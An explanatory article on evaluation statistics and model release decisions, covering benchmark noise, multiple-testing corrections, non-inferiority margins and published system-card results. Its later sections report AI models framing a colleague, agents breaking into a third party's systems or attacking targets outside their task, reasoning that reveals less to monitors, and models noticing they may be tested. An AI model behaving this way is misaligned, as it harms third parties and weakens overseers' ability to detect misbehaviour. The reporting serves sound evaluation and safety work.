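Before running a test, a developer can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which Ai2 describes as the smallest difference that the test can reliably distinguish from noise. *olmo-eval* reports it with each score. The usual definition is

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. In the paired example, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.9, or about 2.5 points. If training had really improved the model by 2 points, the difference would have been significant only about 60% of the time.

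A difference can be statistically significant even when the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag. The gap was significant under one standard test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). HellaSwag has more than 10,000 questions, but it would need about twice as many to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time.

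Kotawala checked the ten best models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, where each model had answered 12,032 questions. The differences in score were too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of adjacent models, or six after accounting for the grouping of questions by subject. Scores for adjacent checkpoints from one training run often differ by even less.

In Miller's example, a test of 198 questions with one answer to each has a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5 points. In a similar example with no sampling noise, a developer needs about 970 questions to detect a change of 3 points.

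The minimum detectable effect matters most when a test finds no significant difference. Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference is about as uncertain as a single score. On BigCodeBench-Hard, this gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a minimum detectable effect of 7.3 points. Tülu 3's score would have had to fall from 11.5 to about 4 before the test could reliably detect the loss, so a report of "no significant regression" would be very weak evidence that the model had not got worse. Reporting the confidence interval is better because it shows the largest plausible loss.

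### Small maths tests

Much of the research on reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on very noisy tests. One question on AIME is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing the random seed that determines which answers a model samples, and found that scores on small maths tests varied by 5 to 15 points.

They then retested models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. These are some of the averages, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

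| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from the same starting model as Open-RS, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

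Reinforcement learning worked better in other cases. It raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on a 500-question version of MATH from 64.3 to between 76 and 80, depending on the method. Noise is unlikely to explain gains that large, though they may come partly from the model learning the expected answer format.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Even an average over several runs can mislead. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested an unchanged 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times on AIME 2024, with eight answers to each problem every time. The averages were 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9. Anyone who had trained the model between the first two tests might have reported a gain of 3.7 points. The average over four contests varied less, at 34.0, 35.1 and 35.3.

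### When the training itself is repeated

Sampling many answers to many questions can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that its training method was better, because training is also partly random. The training seed determines, among other things, the order of the examples and the answers the model samples during reinforcement learning. A second run with the same data and settings but a different seed would produce a different checkpoint.

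Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and less common on HellaSwag. The differences on Natural Questions were probably real, but no change in data or method had caused them. Safety can vary even more. Models trained with two different seeds framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of attempts.

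A developer choosing which checkpoint to release only needs to know which one is better, even if by luck. Choosing a dataset or method for future models also requires knowing whether the gain would recur if the training were repeated. Suppose repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two equally good methods with one run each will typically differ by about 1.4 points through luck in training, even on a test with a million questions. Averaging four runs of each method would halve that difference.

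Repeated training is expensive, and researchers often go without it. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged eight test runs at each checkpoint and stated that these weren't estimates over separate training seeds. With the new method, their 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.5% of SWE-bench Verified at its best checkpoint. The baseline solved 24.7% after the same number of steps and 27.4% at its own best checkpoint, so the gain is 4.8 points or 2.1, depending on the comparison. Without more training runs, it is hard to know how much of the 2.1-point gain would recur.

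### Testing twenty benchmarks at once

A developer who watches many benchmarks will see false alarms. If training changed nothing and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A single "significant" change among 20 benchmark results is weak evidence of a real difference. If the developer runs all 20 tests on ten checkpoints at a 5% significance threshold, and no checkpoint has really changed, about ten results will be false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in a set of 20 depends on how much the benchmarks overlap.

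Kotawala names three common corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must reach p = 0.0025. Holm's compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts everything up to that point. In this invented example, the table shows the five smallest of 20 p-values:

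| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.200 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first result, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

A strict correction makes sense when a developer wants to announce gains, since anyone with 20 results can pick out the most flattering one. It can be a mistake when the developer is looking for harm. Suppose training has caused a loss as large as the minimum detectable effect. An uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting it, but Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests lowers that chance to 41%. Adding more tests would make real losses even harder to find.

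A false alarm leads only to another test, but a missed loss may reach users, so it is sensible to look again at every drop that is significant before correction for multiple tests. With 20 tests at the 5% level, the developer should expect about one false drop for every two checkpoints, because the other half of the false alarms are apparent gains. The developer can then retest only the benchmarks that fell, using more questions and, where possible, new ones.

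### What deltas can miss

A test that is too easy or too hard for a model can hide gains and losses. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range.

Errors in an answer key also shrink the measured difference between checkpoints, as in the earlier example of a half-random key. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, so a perfect model could score about 57%. If a model learns to solve another 10% of the problems, its score will rise by only about 5.7 points. The faults in the opening example cancelled only because both checkpoints lost the same 70 answers.

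Equal score gains don't always mean equal improvements, whether on a single benchmark or a capability index. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes a tenth of a model's mistakes, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The two gains may be equally useful to someone who has to check every answer anyway, but the second is probably much more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

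Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a model goes through ten rounds of training, and each lowers its score on a safety test by half a point. If the test can reliably detect only changes of 2.5 points or more, the developer may find no significant change in any round, even though the model has lost 5 points in all. To catch this, developers can compare each new checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the last released model, as well as with the previous checkpoint. They have to run the reference model through the current harness each time, because its old score may come from different prompts, time limits or software.

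## How are the evaluations combined into a decision to ship?

A developer usually decides whether to ship a new model by comparing it with the one users already have. If the team sets limits in advance on how much the new model may lose on each test, a good average can't hide a serious regression. In accounts published in 2025 and 2026, companies describe a looser process. They test a great deal, but the final decision depends on judgment, and they often respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

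### From cheap tests to sealed ones

The developer first sets the baseline and the harness. The choice of baseline can determine whether a result looks good or bad. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5.

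The harness and the questions have to stay fixed too. In an example from the same card, two models switched order after Anthropic updated a multiple-choice virology test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter.

During training, the developer runs tests that need little computing on every checkpoint. According to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, labs guide training with about 50 prioritized evaluations and report results on a public suite at the end. Low noise matters most in the everyday tests, because the team uses them to compare very similar training runs. Ai2's *olmo-eval* saves computing time by running simple question-and-answer tests directly and setting up an isolated container only for tests that need one, such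 as those that run code the model writes.

At the end of each training stage, the developer runs a broader suite of tests. It is best to choose the final candidate before opening the sealed tests, which nobody on the team has used, because using them to pick the best of even three equally good finalists inflates the winning score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

These tiers also control the cost. This budget uses $100,000 for a full agent suite, the low end of an estimate that Lambert credits to Florian Brand. The other figures are invented:

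| Tests | When | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap development tests | every checkpoint | 100 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Broad suite | end of each stage | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Full agent suite | final candidate and baseline | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The total is $350,000. Running the full agent suite on all 100 checkpoints would cost $10 million.

The developer has to replace a sealed test once it has guided a choice. If the candidate fails a sealed maths test and the team adds maths data in response, the team needs new questions for the final check. OpenAI replaced a test because it was worried about a related problem, contamination. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company then built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed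 between June and August 2026.

Old tests can still catch regressions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that it had found in earlier testing. A model that passes still resists those jailbreaks, but it may be vulnerable to new ones.

### Rules for accepting a candidate

The developer can set a minimum gain, such as 2 points, for the skill that training was meant to improve, and require the whole confidence interval for the change to lie above it. Without this requirement, the developer could ship a model that had changed a great deal without reliably improving at anything.

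For the other skills, the developer needs evidence that the model hasn't become much worse. A non-inferiority margin, an idea from drug trials, is the largest loss the developer will accept. With a margin of 2 points, the candidate passes if the whole interval for its change in score lies above −2. An interval from −1.5 to +0.9 passes. An interval from −5 to +3 does not, although many reports would describe it as "no significant regression" because it contains zero.

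This rule puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to ship the new model. Under an ordinary significance test, a small, noisy benchmark rarely detects a loss, so the team has little reason to improve it. With a margin, the team has to run more questions on that benchmark before it can ship. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that a regression on hateful image prompts "is not statistically significant", which doesn't tell readers how large the regression could be.

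The margin also determines how many questions the developer needs. A model whose accuracy hasn't changed has an 80% chance of passing if the margin is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For a margin of 2 points, the standard error can therefore be at most about 0.7 points. If 8% of the answers change between right and wrong, the developer needs about 1,570 questions.

Hard limits apply to the candidate's own score, regardless of the baseline's. Without them, losses within the margin can add up over many releases. A requirement that the model refuse at least 94% of harmful requests would eventually stop its refusal rate from falling further.

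If the team can't agree on weights, it can use a Pareto comparison. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. OpenAI compared Astra this way on two measures, safe handling of harmful requests and helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. The method is much less useful with many measures. If two models are equally good and luck decides each of 20 tests, the chance that either one leads on all 20 is about 1 in 500,000.

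### A made-up release

Suppose a developer has trained its assistant further to make it a better coding agent. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Baseline | Candidate | Delta | 95% interval | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (the target) | 52.0 | 58.0 | +6.0 | +3.2 to +8.8 | gain of more than 2 | pass |
| Preference win rate against a fixed opponent | 50.0 | 53.0 | +3.0 | +0.6 to +5.4 | loss under 2 | pass |
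| Maths | 71.0 | 72.5 | +1.5 | −0.1 to +3.1 | loss under 2 | pass |
| General knowledge | 78.0 | 77.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 to +0.4 | loss under 2 | pass |
| Precise instructions | 80.0 | 79.2 | −0.8 | −2.6 to +1.0 | loss under 2 | unclear |
| Long documents | 66.0 | 67.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 to +3.4 | loss under 2 | pass |
| Harmful requests declined | 96.0 | 92.5 | −3.5 | −4.9 to −2.1 | loss under 1, and at least 94 | **fail** |
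| Harmless requests answered | 91.0 | 95.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 to +5.6 | loss under 1 | pass |
| Plain average | 73.0 | 74.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 to +2.1 | none | |

A developer who looked only at the average would ship this model, because the gain is well above the noise. The average would fall only if declining harmful requests counted more than four times as much as any other row.

The coding result also supports shipping, because it meets the required gain. But the candidate fails the margin for harmful requests, where the whole interval lies beyond the permitted loss of 1 point. Its score of 92.5 is also below the hard minimum of 94, so it would fail even if the baseline had scored the same.

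On precise instructions, however, the candidate may have lost as much as 2.6 points or nothing at all, so the developer doesn't yet know whether the loss is acceptable. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval. If the measured change stayed at −0.8, the new interval would run from −1.7 to +0.1 and the candidate would pass.

Neither model wins a Pareto comparison, because the candidate scores higher on five tests and lower on three. Even if the developer counts only differences larger than the noise, the candidate is better on three tests and worse on one.

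In the two safety rows, the candidate complies with 75 of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 40, and refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless ones instead of 90. It has probably become more willing to answer everything, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. To fix this, the developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, train the model further, or add a classifier that blocks harmful requests. Any of these may change the other results, so the developer has to rerun every evaluation in the table, with new harmful prompts if the old ones guided the fix.

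### What developers have disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had a similar regression. The table shows Anthropic's results for the model and its predecessor on the API, where other companies build on the model, and on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. The API tests used no system prompt.

| Version | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
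|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On the API, the drop was more than a point even allowing for the published error margins, so a one-point margin would have blocked the release. On claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt closed the gap. Anthropic also says that its grading is deliberately strict, and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. The tests left out the company's other production safeguards. These are reasonable grounds for shipping, though they are weaker for API customers who don't write comparable safety instructions.

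For the most dangerous capabilities, crossing a limit usually changes how a model is released. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the new model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Partly because of these scores, the company treats the model as possibly able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. The public version, Fable 5.1, has classifiers that block such help, and only vetted users get the more permissive Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an earlier arrangement in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the queries that the safeguards caught. Those safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

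Safeguards of this kind can also lower a model's scores. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although their weights are identical, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Safeguards also complicate testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outsiders who tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which tasks the older model had answered. A developer therefore has to test the complete system users will get, including any model that takes over when a safeguard is triggered.

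OpenAI's safety work on Astra delayed parts of its development and release. The company also paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems. It then introduced alignment tests that a new Astra model has to pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. (OpenAI had already promised after the GPT-4o episode that behavioural problems could block a launch.)

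OpenAI released Astra even though it scored substantially worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability, a safety measure of how well a monitoring system can detect misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI justified the release by citing tests in which Astra respected restrictions more often.

But those two results aren't independent. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so part of the improvement may come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. Tests of the model's actions don't have this weakness. In one such test, Sol attacked systems outside its assigned task in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

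Google's reporting was less consistent. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised the White House in 2023 for major releases. Google did publish unfavourable results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, the technical report showed that the model did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on safety, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for image prompts. A company that publishes such a result takes more criticism than one that publishes nothing, so the number of regressions in public reports is a poor way to compare companies.

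Developers say more about which safety tests they kept out of training than about which capability tests they did. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Lambert says no lab discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it tried to improve on.

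### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can find problems that the company's own tests miss. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

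Outside evaluators have limited time and access. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. At one reasoning setting, 41.1% of the model's samples mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic says that input from outside testers contributes to its launch decisions, which falls short of giving them a veto. Outsiders also can't easily tell what result would have changed a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a new risk threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants the company to explain what higher score would have triggered the next biological threshold.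 Anthropic could answer that question by setting a limit before testing, at least for risks that a score can measure.

### Weights, costs and delays

Like weights, margins require a team to decide how much each evaluation matters, for example by allowing a loss of 2 points in maths and 1 point in safety. But margins also limit the loss on each evaluation, whereas with a weighted average, a large enough gain in coding can make up for any loss in safety.

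A rule about acceptable losses does not settle which model to ship when two candidates both pass, or when none does. The team still has to choose between, say, a model that codes better and one that is more careful. Two nearly identical models can also get different results, because a loss just inside the limit passes and one just outside it fails. OpenAI also had to weigh one quality against another when it decided to accept lower monitorability for better behaviour. If a team writes down such a judgment and its reasons, other people can at least dispute it.

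Broad testing is expensive, and tiers only partly solve this. They save money by leaving the most expensive tests until late, when problems are also most expensive to fix. If only the full agent suite can reveal that a model has started deleting other people's files, the developer may not find out until after months of training. A small team may be unable to afford the full suite, but it can test fewer skills and say which ones it left out.

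A developer also can't work out what to test just by spending more money. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that creating meaningful benchmarks for the most capable models is harder than raising scores, which is expensive but well understood.

Many gates can also stop good models. Suppose a developer sets margins on 20 independent tests, and each gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. The chance of passing all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The developer can fix this with wider margins or more questions:

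| Margin, in standard errors | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% |

With a margin of 2 points, the last row requires a standard error of 0.4 points. If 8% of answers change, each test needs 5,000 questions to reach that, which is more than many benchmarks have. A more practical plan is to reserve strict gates for a few results, such as the safety tests and the skills users depend on most, and to treat a drop on any other test as a reason to investigate further. This plan protects the other skills less.

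Delaying a release can also cause harm, because users keep the old model in the meantime. If OpenAI had blocked Astra over monitorability alone, its users would have stayed with a model that attacked out-of-bounds systems in more than half of one set of tests. But Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it could do more damage when it misbehaves. The developer has to compare the risk of releasing the candidate with the risk of keeping the current model, and the candidate's test scores cover only part of that comparison.
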